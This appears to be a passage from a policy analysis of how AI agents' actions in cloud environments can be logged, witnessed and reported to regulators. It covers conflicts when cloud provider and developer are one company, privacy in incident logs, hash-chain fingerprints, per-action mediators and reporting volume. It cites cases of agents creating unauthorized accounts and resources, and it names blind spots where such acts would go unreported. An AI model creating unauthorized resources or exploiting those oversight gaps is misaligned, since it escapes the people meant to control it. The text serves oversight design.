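The audit log doesn't show what task the agent was given, so if the cloud company reported everything unusual, most reports would concern legitimate work. A workable reporting duty would cover only events that are suspicious whatever the task, such as one customer's workload using another customer's stolen credentials. The cloud company could also keep the relevant log for a year, which would cost little and wouldn't require accusing anyone.

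A law requiring cloud companies to report AI developers fails when the cloud company is also the developer. If a Gemini agent created an unauthorized account on Google Cloud, Google would have to report itself. A separate compliance department might help, but it would still work for the same company. A cloud company that has invested in the developer also has a reason to interpret its duty narrowly.

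Victims and other hosts are better placed to report such cases, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. But a host can report only what happens on its own platform, so if an integrated provider's agent created a resource in the provider's own account, nobody outside the company would report it.

### Confidentiality, privacy and cost

Publishing every log would remove the company's control of its records, but it would also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident, because agent traces can contain customers' documents, passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring its training does.

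Regulators can receive confidential information without publishing it, and California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The public therefore has to trust the regulator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the regulator has the staff and access to check what it receives.

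Hash chains reveal the least private information, because the witness receives only fingerprints. Someone could still identify an easily guessed entry by hashing every likely version and comparing the results, so the developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Hash chains also require sending very little data. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute comes to about 46 kilobytes a day.

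Checking every action before it happens adds more overhead. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their mediator delays each request and needs an extra program beside every workload. If the mediator fails, agents can't act at all. That may be acceptable for an agent that creates administrator accounts, but not for one that answers customers' questions overnight.

Reporting every unauthorized resource would overwhelm regulators. The company in the earlier example, with ten unauthorized events a day, would file 3,650 reports a year, most of them about harmless buckets. But large developers already have to send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state could ask them to include the number of unauthorized resources their agents created, how they found each one, and how long it had existed.
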